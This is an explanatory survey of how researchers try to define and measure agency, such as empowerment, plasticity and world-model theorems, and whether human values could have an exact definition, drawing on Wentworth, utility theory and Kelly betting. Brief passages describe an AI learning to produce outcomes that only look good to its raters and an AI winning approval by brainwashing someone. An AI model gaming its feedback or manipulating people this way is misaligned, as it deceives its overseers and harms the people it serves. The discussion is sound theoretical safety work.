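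### Acting differently if the world worked differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly and blocks the water as well as if someone had designed it to. An observer who looks only at what the rock does might conclude that it has the goal of stopping the flow, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

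In their example, another mouse can go left or right across ice. It reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, while going left finds it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learns this from repeated trials, it starts going left. The experimenter can also change the ice so that the mouse usually slips. The mouse should then aim left to reach cheese on the right, and if it does, it is choosing its direction because of where that leads.

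The test demands more than observation, because someone has to change the system's environment and make sure the system can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues turn the test into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and which are the goals they serve. The test also works for very simple behaviour, because even a single yes-or-no choice can change when its consequences change. Orseau and colleagues' comparison is uninformative in that case, because a goal can hardly explain one such choice more briefly than a rule does.

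A thermostat alone fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for successful actions. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most programs trained this way, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't.

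This conclusion is reasonable for a thermostat but awkward for the AI systems that worry safety researchers. After its training has ended, a language model may still change its plan if someone tells it that a tool now works differently. Whether it passes the test depends on what the experimenter counts as informing the model, and on whether the tool's description is part of the model's world or just another input.

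### Influence in both directions

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv took a different approach in 2005, with a measure that doesn't mention goals. An agent's empowerment is the channel capacity from its actions to what it later observes:

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; O),

where A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions, O is the observation that follows them, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions.

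A person with two switches, each controlling a lamp they can see, can bring about four distinguishable results, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If one lamp burns out, their empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the working lamp's switch then does the opposite of what it should 11% of the time, it falls to half a bit, the capacity of Shannon's noisy line with the same error rate. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes dividing empowerment by the energy used, which would account for part of the effort that measures of optimization leave out.

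*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the measure depends on what an agent could do, not on what it does. Someone asleep next to the two switches still has 2 bits. A thermostat likewise has up to one bit per decision, because its switch could be on or off whatever rule it follows. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) builds a definition of agency on this idea. A system qualifies if it has at least two feasible actions that make a difference to the future outside it, so a system that moves a lot but has only one available action does not qualify.

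Empowerment is a channel capacity, so by Shannon's coding theorem it is the highest rate at which an agent could reliably send messages to its own future senses. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that this operational interpretation concerns coding over many repeated uses of the channel. The rate is precisely defined, but few people who ask about agency want to know it. For example, a prisoner with a lamp that can show 1,024 colours has ten bits of empowerment, while a prisoner who can only unlock the door or leave it locked has one bit, even though the second has far more control over the things that matter to most prisoners.

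An agent also has to respond to what it observes. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) call this plasticity and measure it as the largest amount of information that can flow from an agent's observations to its later actions, over a given set of environments. To separate this from the flow in the other direction, they extend directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. At each step, directed information counts only what past observations reveal about the next action beyond what past actions already reveal, so a system that always does the same thing has zero plasticity.

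An agent's actions are its environment's inputs, and its observations are the environment's outputs. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment over it, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

Abel and colleagues then prove that the two quantities can trade off against each other. For a particular agent in a particular environment, the two quantities, measured over the same period, add up to the mutual information between actions and observations, given what happened before. With ten binary actions and ten binary observations, this sum can't exceed ten bits, so an agent that uses all ten to influence its environment has none left for responding to it. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light.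 In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse can only react. In the last, the lever controls the light completely. Each room along the way gives the mouse more control and leaves it less to learn. The limit applies only when both quantities cover the same period, so an agent can observe first and act later.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. This correctly excludes rocks and clocks that nothing can influence, but thermostats are harder to classify. A thermostat has plasticity wherever the temperature varies unpredictably. However, Abel and colleagues point out that every agent has zero plasticity in an environment without randomness, because nothing the agent observes could have been otherwise. Empowerment mirrors plasticity, so an agent that follows a fixed rule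 without any randomness has zero empowerment when one considers only that rule. In that case, neither a thermostat nor a chess program that always makes the same move in the same position is an agent. Both qualify if one instead takes the maximum empowerment over all the rules each system could have followed, so the classification depends on which alternatives one counts as open to the system.

### Four choices an observer has to make

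Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every definition of agency will face this difficulty. They borrow a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system has any one of these features requires the observer to make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call a set of these four choices, one for each feature, a reference frame.

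1. Boundary: someone holding a stick can reasonably treat it as part of the body or as part of the surroundings. In a learning program, the agent could be the whole neural network or only its last few layers. A thermostat could be the box on the wall, or the box and the heater.
2. Source of action: a bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Kenton and colleagues' method can make this distinction, but its results depend on which variables the causal model contains. With one set of variables it may find an agent, and with another it may not.
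3. Goal: people can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. To exclude such cases, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction.
4. Adaptation: a thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule never changes. It is adaptive if a change of output is enough, and not adaptive if the rule itself has to change.

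Agency requires all of these features, so if each depends on a choice, agency does too. Abel and colleagues describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of reference frames and a formal proof to later work.

The argument shows that an observer has to make choices, but not that those choices are arbitrary. An engineer repairing a heating system has good reasons to draw the boundary in one place rather than another. The premises also allow for some systems to be agents in every frame that anyone would defend, as adult humans probably are. A definition could be exact and useful for such systems even if it gave no single answer about whether thermostats are agents.

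Entropy is also relative to the probabilities that someone assigns to a source, but wrong probabilities make the code longer by an amount that anyone can measure. Someone who treats the four letters of Shannon's example as equally likely uses two binary digits per letter, when 1.75 on average would be enough. In general, coding with probabilities qᵢ when the true ones are pᵢ wastes an average of Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ) bits per symbol. Two engineers who disagree about the probabilities can test them by each compressing the next thousand pages from the source and comparing the lengths.

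The measures based on Dennett's idea have a similar test for goals, because a better goal predicts behaviour better, but they have no such test for where to draw the agent's boundary. Someone who studies the thermostat and someone who studies the thermostat along with its designers are predicting different things, so neither can show that the other's description is wasteful. People who choose different frames often have no common task on which to compare them, which makes agency's dependence on a frame a worse problem than entropy's dependence on a model.

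### A model of the world inside every capable agent

Theorems can show that a definition is useful even when people disagree about borderline cases, as Shannon's theorems did for his definition of information. The strongest theorem of this kind about agents is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, in the sense that someone can calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices.

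The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action and never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it sees the current state completely. A goal is a sequence of up to n smaller goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Given any of these goals, the agent acts by a fixed rule, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

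√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two incompatible options. For example, a robot might stand next to a lever that sometimes opens a door. Before pulling the lever 100 times, it must predict whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times, and it succeeds if the prediction is correct. A competent robot chooses the likelier prediction. By varying k and noting where the robot's choice changes, an observer learns how often the door opens. If the choice changes at around k = 70, the robot acts as if the door opens about 70% of the time, and because the robot is competent, this must be close to the true rate.

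Suppose an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If an event has a probability of one half, the agent's knowledge of that probability has an error of at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate on goals of 10,001 steps must know such a probability to within about 0.022. But the theorem is weak for rare events. With 101 steps and 90% of the best success rate, the error for an event with a probability of one in a thousand can be nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore be generally competent while knowing little about rare accidents.

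Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a small average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

A second theorem shows that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. It can always choose the best action without revealing anything about the probabilities. The thermostat doesn't need one either, because it pursues a single goal and the main theorem applies only to agents that can pursue many.

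This result clearly improves on the good regulator theorem of 1970. Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimizes the entropy of its environment follows a fixed rule. That rule may be to do the same thing in every state, which would be a very poor model of the environment. The theorem therefore does not prove that every good controller contains a model of what it controls, though people often cite it as proof of this.

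The new theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which no robot or person does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of what is relevant. Both versions assume that the agent is already competent at given goals, so they can't show whether an unfamiliar system has a goal or what that goal is.

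### Momentum, fitness or life

Richard Ngo asked in a 2018 essay whether rationality is more like momentum or more like biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and it obeys exact laws whatever the moving object is made of. Fitness is also real and helps biologists explain evolution, but no formula gives an animal's fitness from a description of its body, because fitness also depends on predators, climate, diseases and many other details. A trait that raises fitness in one place may lower it in another. If rationality is like fitness, it can explain why capable minds tend to succeed, but we should not expect a compact theory that predicts what a particular mind will do.

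In 2018, Ngo thought it was a mistake to expect a general theory of agents, but he later changed his mind and began looking for one himself. His change of mind is some evidence that the comparison with fitness is less discouraging than it first looks. A concept can depend on endless detail and still have a place in an exact theory if someone can measure it. Biologists have proved exact theorems about how populations evolve that take fitness as an input, and they measure fitness in the field. Shannon's theorems likewise take the probabilities of a source as an input.

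Momentum also depends on a frame, so frame dependence doesn't decide between the two comparisons either. A suitcase on a moving train has momentum relative to someone standing beside the track, but none relative to a seated passenger. Physicists accept this because an exact rule converts one observer's figure into the other's, and because momentum is conserved for both. Nobody has found a rule that converts the agency of a thermostat into the agency of a thermostat with its designers. Such a rule would be strong evidence that agency is like momentum.

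Agency may also be like life. Living things share a family of mechanisms, including metabolism, growth, reproduction and repair, but some things have only some of them. A fire grows and consumes fuel, and a mule can't reproduce. Biologists made progress on each mechanism without first agreeing on a definition of life. On this view, empowerment, plasticity, goal-directedness and world models are measures of separate ingredients, and a thermostat has only some of these ingredients. Several of them may have an exact theory, even if agency as a whole has none.

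*A Matter of Time* (2026) connects agency to life more directly. It objects that if a system counts as an agent whenever an observer can identify a state it prefers, the word no longer distinguishes a cell from a flame, a hurricane or a thermostat. All four can show stable behaviour, but what counts as success has a different origin in each. The paper instead starts from systems that build and maintain themselves, as cells do, and describes how their parts produce one another. This gives a principled way to choose the boundary, but it would probably exclude software that pursues a goal without maintaining the computer it runs on, which is the case AI safety researchers most want to cover.

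### Agency and the six conditions

Agency does worst on the fixed success criterion. Communication engineers agreed on whether a message had arrived before they had a theory, while researchers on agency don't agree about the simplest example:

| Proposal | Main requirement | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A goal predicts the behaviour better than a rule | Borderline |
| Kenton and colleagues | Behaviour changes if its effects change | Only together with its designers |
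| MacDermott and colleagues | Behaviour fits some goal better than chance | Highest possible score |
| Abel and colleagues | Some plasticity and some empowerment | Depends on the alternatives considered |

Other proposals add to the disagreement. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires an agent to appraise how significant a situation is. A thermostat only compares two temperatures, so it doesn't qualify. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't establish agency, since a thermostat responds to its surroundings but can't evaluate alternatives. The paper's condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it can only rule agency out.

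Researchers also disagree about which details a definition of agency should leave out. Orseau and colleagues ignore a system's internal structure, the 2026 hierarchy depends on it, and Kenton and colleagues sometimes have to include the system's history. Each choice is reasonable for some purposes, but no theorem can show which one is right until researchers agree on what question the definition should answer.

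The mathematics for measuring agency already exists, and much of it comes from Shannon's information theory. A system's goals are much easier to infer from thousands of similar decisions than from one. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure of goal-directedness can change when circumstances do, and that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. People who fear a dangerous agent often worry about what it will do in a new situation, and an average over familiar situations may be of little use for predicting that.

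Empowerment has matching bounds because it is a channel capacity, and some agents reach the limit on the sum of empowerment and plasticity. Neither result shows how well an agent can pursue a goal. The world-model theorem comes closer, since it connects success at goals to knowledge of the environment.

Tests are easy to run in small simulated worlds, and some now use language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a goal. They found that this differs from how well the models perform and is consistent across tasks. The consistency is encouraging because a measure that didn't track a real property would be unlikely to show it. But the 2026 paper also notes that behavioural experiments can identify a system's goal, even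 in principle, only under strong assumptions, such as that the system pursues the goal perfectly and that the experimenter can redesign its surroundings. It therefore also looks for representations of the goal inside the models.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, still lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things researchers need. In the meantime, it recommends measuring an AI system's time horizon, the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which it succeeds about half the time. People can agree on whether a system has completed a task, while definitions of agency lack such a clear criterion. Time horizon tracks how much a system can do on its own, but not which goals it would pursue if nobody had set it a task.

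## What an exact theory of values would need

Even a perfect measure of agency would not show whether an agent has the goals people want it to have. To check this, or to give an AI system suitable goals, its makers need an account of what people value. John Wentworth has argued that a rough account is not enough.

### Why a rough definition may fail

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth starts from what he calls the obvious stupid idea, which is to have people label outcomes as good or bad and train an AI to bring about the good ones. People sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so the AI can learn to produce whatever looks good to them. The AI may also learn a goal that matches the labels during training but not elsewhere, much as evolution selected humans for having children and humans went on to use condoms. These faults cause trouble when a powerful AI searches hard for whatever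 scores best. They seem minor at first because most things that look good in everyday life are good.

A proxy, or measurable stand-in for what someone wants, stops being a good one once people optimize for it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. In a story Wentworth retells, a Soviet nail factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight.

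Wentworth uses Shannon's mutual information as a counterexample to the common view that every definition will eventually fail like this. In the example, engineers designing a secure device worry that its radio emissions will reveal its internal signals. They make sure that the emissions have zero correlation with those signals, but correlation only detects whether one quantity tends to rise or fall steadily with the other. A clever adversary finds a subtler pattern and reads the signals anyway. If the engineers had made the mutual information zero, there would have been no pattern to find.

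Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and the radio signal is Y = X². Their correlation is zero, because X and XY both have an average of (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0. But an eavesdropper can tell from Y whether X is 0. Since X determines Y, their mutual information is the entropy of Y, ⅓ × 1.58 + ⅔ × 0.58 = 0.92 bits. The radio signal therefore reveals more than half of the 1.58 bits in X.

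If two signals have zero mutual information, they are independent, so an adversary who sees one can do no better than guess the other, whatever method they use. This robustness makes mutual information what Wentworth calls a True Name, and he wants one for human values, "insofar as such a thing exists". With True Names for goals and optimizers, engineers could also inspect a trained system to see what it is pursuing.

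### Objections to the example

One reader objected that nobody can confirm mutual information is exactly zero. If someone tosses two unconnected coins three times each and both happen to land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from this sample is 0.92 bits. The components of a real device also affect each other slightly, so their true mutual information is almost certainly above zero.

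Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization and that approximation does little harm. If a proxy is always within one point of the true value on a 100-point scale, the outcome that maximizes the proxy is at most two points worse than the best outcome, because the proxy can overrate the chosen outcome by at most one point and underrate the best by at most one. A proxy fails badly only if it is far off somewhere and the optimizer ends up there. For example, the number of nails is a reasonable measure of output when the nails are ordinary, but not when they are the size of thumbtacks.

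His reply works for a proxy that is close to the truth everywhere, but a small average error doesn't guarantee that. For example, a device might choose a new 128-bit key for each message and broadcast the whole key once in a thousand messages. It would leak an average of only 0.128 bits per message, but an adversary could read one message in a thousand.

The engineers also have to apply the definition to the right variables. Another reader pointed out that a radio signal can reveal nothing about a key by itself but reveal the whole key when combined with the device's electricity use. If the key and the electricity use are independent random binary digits, and the radio signal is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, neither measurement has any mutual information with the key, but together they determine it. The remedy is to require zero mutual information between the key and everything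 the adversary observes, taken together. This only helps if the engineers know what the adversary observes, and they may have overlooked the device's vibrations or magnetic coupling between two components. A proof covers every way of analysing the signals in their model, but it doesn't cover signals they left out. The definition's defenders still consider this a large gain, since one proof rules out many unforeseen attacks and the engineers can see from its assumptions what to check.

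### Whether values have a True Name

Some concepts may not have a True Name at all. One critic asked what the True Name of a crab or a ghost would be, and added that even an exact theory can be too remote from what people care about. The standard model of particle physics covers all the important physics of protein folding, but researchers still needed AlphaFold, a machine-learning system, to predict the shapes of proteins. A defender answered that basically every concept looks messy until someone clears it up, and that much of Newton's early writing on optics is just a list of facts. This answer is encouraging, but its examples all involve concepts that somebody did clear up.

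Wentworth would accept a pointer to people's values, meaning a procedure that finds them without anyone having to describe them in full. For example, what makes a nail valuable is complicated, but competition among nail makers with reputations to protect leads them to produce good nails, and the mathematics of such markets is fairly simple. A critic replied that markets do this only under conditions close to today's, and would fail if the manufacturers became too clever. Wentworth answered that the mathematics shows when to expect such failures.

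A carpenter can tell whether a nail holds, but with human values, choosing the procedure is itself a moral question. Another reader described his own preferences as inconsistent, easy to manipulate and possibly concerned with things that don't exist, such as ghosts. An AI that acted on his present preferences would inherit these faults, while one that aimed for his later approval could get it by brainwashing him. He would have to use the same messy preferences to choose any compromise between the two.

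Wentworth agrees that if able people with strong incentives had long tried and failed to find a True Name, that would be evidence that none exists. He thinks there is little such evidence so far, because few people have the skill to find True Names. He counts Shannon among those few.

### What consistent preferences determine

When a reader asked Wentworth why the search for values should lead to questions about agents and models of the world, he replied with an imaginary conversation between a philosopher and a researcher. The philosopher mentions that Alice and Bob both want an apple, and the researcher asks what "wanting" is. The philosopher suggests a utility function, which comes from a theorem in the 1944 book on game theory by John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The researcher asks what the function's inputs are and learns that they are variables in Alice's and Bob's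 models of the world, which raises the question of how such a variable comes to stand for an actual apple. Natural latents and condensation are attempts to answer that question.

The theorem is about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with known probabilities. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of the theorem's assumptions, lists four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
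- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected value of u.

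Suppose Alice would rather go to the sea than the mountains, and rather go to the mountains than stay at home. We can set her utility u to 1 for the sea and 0 for home. By continuity, some gamble between the sea and home is as good to her as a guaranteed trip to the mountains. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of the sea, u is 0.7 for the mountains. By independence, we can replace the mountains in any other gamble with this 70% chance of the sea and 30% chance of home. Every gamble then becomes one between the sea and home, and Alice prefers the one with the better chance of the sea. A coin toss between the mountains and home has a utility of 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of the sea, so she would prefer a 40% chance of the sea.

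The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, but Alice's choices do determine that going from home to the mountains is 70% as big an improvement for her as going from home to the sea.

Shannon's axioms for entropy produce one formula that applies to every source, whereas the formula from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms depends on a utility function u that differs between agents. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, so do the exact opposite preferences, with −u in place of u. The theorem therefore applies equally to a kind person and to someone with the reverse preferences, and it does not determine which consistent preferences are worth having.

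People's values are hard to infer from their behaviour, because people make mistakes. A person who loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that we can't work out what a person wants from behaviour without some assumption about how the person goes wrong, and that preferring the simplest explanation can't replace that assumption.

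People also disagree about whether advanced AI systems would satisfy the axioms. The usual argument that they would is that others could exploit a system that didn't. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each exchange, and after three exchanges it has the item it started with and three fewer pennies. *Money-Pump Arguments* presents such arguments as compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

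The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms. Whether advanced AI systems will satisfy them depends on further assumptions, and he thinks a crucial one is probably false. He focuses on the completeness axiom. Someone may have no preference between a career in music and one in law, and still have none after the law firm raises its offer slightly. Someone who was indifferent between the two careers would take the higher offer, so this lack of preference is different from indifference. Such a person could trade the better-paid law job for the music job, then the music job for the worse-paid law job, and end up worse off. Thornley points out that they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down.

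One critic replied that money pumps, combined with a standard result from statistics, do amount to a theorem of the kind Thornley denies. Thornley answered that the money pump shows only that preferences must not be circular, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. If his rule works as he claims, an AI could avoid exploitation without a utility function. That would matter a great deal for predicting how the AI will act, but less for a theory of human values, because even an AI that satisfies all four axioms could want anything.

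### What a tip is worth

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found a case where information has an exact value. He wanted to know what Shannon's rate of transmission means when nobody uses a code. Engineers had been designing radar detectors to maximize this rate, though no theorem justified doing so. One solution was to use von Neumann's utility theory to measure how bad each kind of error is. Kelly objected that this measure would usually depend on things outside the communication system, and that the method was too general to shed light on communication because it applied to nearly every human activity, so he analysed a single gambler instead.

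The gambler bets at even money on baseball games between equally matched teams, and he receives the results over a private wire before they become public. If the wire is always accurate, he stakes everything and doubles his money each time. If it is accurate only 60% of the time, staking everything still gives the highest expected winnings, but the first wrong tip ruins him. After 100 bets, his average capital would be about 83 million times what he started with, but that average comes entirely from the case in which he never loses, which has a probability of less than one in 10^22.

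Kelly therefore let him stake a fixed share f of his capital on each game. In the long run, the number of times his capital doubles per bet is

G = 0.6 log₂(1 + f) + 0.4 log₂(1 − f).

The best share is f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%, which gives

G = 1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.029 bits,

or growth of about 2% per bet. This is exactly the mutual information between the tip and the result. If he raises his stake to 40%, his capital slowly shrinks.

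Kelly's result gives mutual information a second operational meaning. Shannon had shown that it determines how many digits per second a line can carry reliably, and Kelly showed that it also determines how fast a gambler's money can grow using tips sent over the line. His proof covered only gamblers who always stake the same fractions of their money after the same tip. Leo Breiman showed in 1961 that Kelly's strategy also outperforms other strategies in the long run, and in 1988 Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved that mutual information limits how much a signal can increase the growth rate of ordinary investments.

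The logarithm appears because gains multiply when the gambler reinvests them, so their logarithms add and the law of large numbers applies. Kelly stressed that it has nothing to do with how the gambler values money. If his wife let him bet only one dollar a week, without reinvesting his winnings, he should bet the whole dollar on the team that the wire predicts will win. He would then gain an average of 20 cents a week if the tips were right 60% of the time, and 60 cents if they were right 80% of the time. The more reliable tips would earn him three times as much, although they contain almost ten times as much information.

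In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, the economist Samuelson (1971) accepted that someone who follows Kelly's rule for long enough will almost certainly end up richer than someone who doesn't. But he denied that everyone should therefore follow it, however many bets there are, because the rare outcomes in which the rule's follower ends up poorer may be bad enough to outweigh the others. For example, a bettor whose utility is −1/w, where w is her wealth, loses twice as much utility when her wealth halves as she gains when it doubles. With the same tips, she should stake only about 10% of her wealth.

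*A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes yet another criterion, average growth divided by its variability. By that standard, the best decision is not to bet at all. Four people who receive the same 60% tips and make no mistakes can thus behave very differently:

| What the bettor maximizes | Share of capital to stake |
|---|---|
| Expected money | 100% |
| Long-run growth (Kelly's rule) | 20% |
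| Expected value of −1/w | 10% |
| Average growth divided by its variability | 0% |

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) conceded that Samuelson was right in theory but argued that Kelly's rule is still very useful. He described 1,000 simulated sequences of 700 bets, each returning an average of 14% more than the stake. Kelly's rule multiplied the investor's capital more than a hundredfold in 166 of the sequences, but lost 98% of it in the worst one. Halving the stakes reduced the worst loss to about 86%, but only one sequence then produced a hundredfold gain.

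Some people's attitude to risk seems to depend on whether gains compound. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when their gains multiplied and as if they cared about expected money when their gains added. This supports Kelly's view that the logarithm comes more from the situation than from personal taste. It doesn't refute Samuelson, whose objection is about what people should do if their tastes differ. Kelly could put an exact value on the tips because he had already decided that the gambler wanted long-run growth.

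### Qian's theory of value

Qian's 2026 preprint extends Kelly's result to agents in general. His formula for value is V = Σ kᵢ ln eᵢ, where eᵢ is the amount of a resource spent on purpose i and kᵢ is the weight of that purpose. The formula depends mainly on his axiom of scale invariance. Under this axiom, multiplying every amount by the same factor changes total value by the same amount however the agent has divided the resource. Going from one hour to two on a purpose must then add as much value as going from four hours to eight. Given his other axioms, only a logarithm has this property. An agent with eight hours and two purposes weighted 3 and 1 maximizes V by spending six hours on the first and two on the second.

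Qian justifies the axiom by the lack of a privileged unit for the resource, but the axiom is a stronger requirement than that. If we replace the logarithms with square roots, measuring time in minutes instead of hours multiplies every total by √60, so no comparison between two allocations changes. Square roots also satisfy his axioms of diminishing returns and additivity, but the agent should now spend 7.2 hours on the first purpose and 0.8 on the second. The source coding theorem settled a similar choice between entropy and its alternatives. Qian would need a comparable theorem to settle whether the agent should spend six hours or 7.2 on the first purpose.

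Qian also derives the logarithm from compounding, as Kelly did. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* had already made the underlying argument, that maximizing the average logarithm of wealth is the same as maximizing its growth rate over time. In the version of 3 June 2026, Qian presented the two derivations as independent. He now calls them "kin", because the scale axiom already reflects how compounding works, although an appendix still contains the old claim that they share no premises. The logarithmic formula derived from the scale axiom weights each purpose by how much the agent cares about it, while the one derived from compounding weights each possible state of the world by its probability.

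Under Qian's coding theorem of value, a signal Y about the world X can add at most I(X;Y) to an agent's growth. The bound is tight, but it does not include the goal weights kᵢ. All the agents it covers have the same goal, to grow their budgets. Shannon's source coding theorem gives a practical meaning to entropy, the quantity in his axioms. Qian's theorem gives a practical meaning to mutual information, which already had one from the work of Shannon and Kelly, but Qian's own measure of value still has none.

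Qian's second law measures how much growth the gambler loses through false beliefs. If he wrongly thinks that his tips are right 80% of the time, he stakes 60% of his capital on each game and loses about 8% per bet. The tips could add 0.029 bits of growth per bet, but his overconfidence wastes 0.151. Qian equates this waste with misalignment, but it would be zero for an AI that understood the world perfectly and had terrible goals, which AI safety researchers would usually call misaligned.

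Qian tested the theory on language models. In the main test, ten models answered multiple-choice questions and sorted texts by topic or by what the writer wanted. For each model and task, he calculated the mutual information between the model's answers and the correct ones. He also calculated how fast a bettor's wealth would grow if the bettor relied on those answers. He used some of the questions to learn how reliable the answers were and the rest to place the bets. The growth rate rose almost one for one with mutual information, with a slope of 0.935. When he added tests of reasoning, step-by-step computation and programming, the slope was 0.953.

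These figures are weaker evidence than they look. As Qian acknowledges, growth equals mutual information by arithmetic if one learns the reliabilities from the same questions one bets on. On new questions, the two should still nearly agree for any source with stable reliability, even a barometer. The tests show that the models' reliability was fairly stable, but they don't involve anything the models value.

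A later experiment, with copies of Claude Opus 4.8 betting in a shared market, came closer to a real test. Differences in the agents' growth closely matched differences in their information. In one condition, two signals were worth one bit together but nothing separately, and the agents worked out how to combine them. But the experiment did not support Qian's formula for how far a population's average goal drifts from the intended one. The formula assumes that agents keep a range of goals, but in all 72 runs their goals converged. Qian had committed in advance to dropping predictions that failed, and he now treats the formula as pure mathematics. Nobody has independently replicated his results.

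### What would count as getting values right

Qian and Kelly both began with a goal that nobody in their models disputes. Kelly's gambler can count his money, as a telephone engineer can count errors. A theory of human values has no agreed measure of success to start from, because people who disagree about values also disagree about what it would mean to get them right. Utility theory avoids this problem by accepting whatever consistent preferences an agent has, so it can't help someone who wonders whether to keep or change them.

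Much of the detail in human values is also hard to leave out, because what people value is the subject of the theory. A pointer to those values might avoid this problem, since a short procedure for finding them can produce a complicated result. But its designer still has to decide which of a person's reactions reveal their values and which are mistakes or the effects of manipulation, and that decision requires the detail again.

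The available mathematics is good at describing the choices of an agent whose goals are given, and it is still growing. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) carries over standard results about cause and effect to utility. The mathematics for saying what a goal refers to is less mature. In the online discussion *Do we have the right kind of math*, one contributor was hopeful that recent work in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, would eventually lead to serious insights into agency, but thought they were still quite far off.

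The law of large numbers helps a gambler who bets every week, because over many bets a good rule almost certainly wins. It is less useful for the decisions that worry AI safety researchers most, such as whether to give an AI system powers that nobody can take back. People may make such a decision only once, and a rule that wins in the long run doesn't help them if they can't recover from a bad first result.

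The only tight bounds in this area limit how much information can help an agent with a given goal. No theorem yet limits how well any procedure could find out what people value, and it is hard to see how one could until someone defines success. Tests also need a definition of success. Researchers can easily ask people whether they approve of what an AI has done, and in ordinary cases the answers are probably a good guide to what they value. But approval is the proxy Wentworth started with, and he expects it to fail when a powerful AI optimizes for it.
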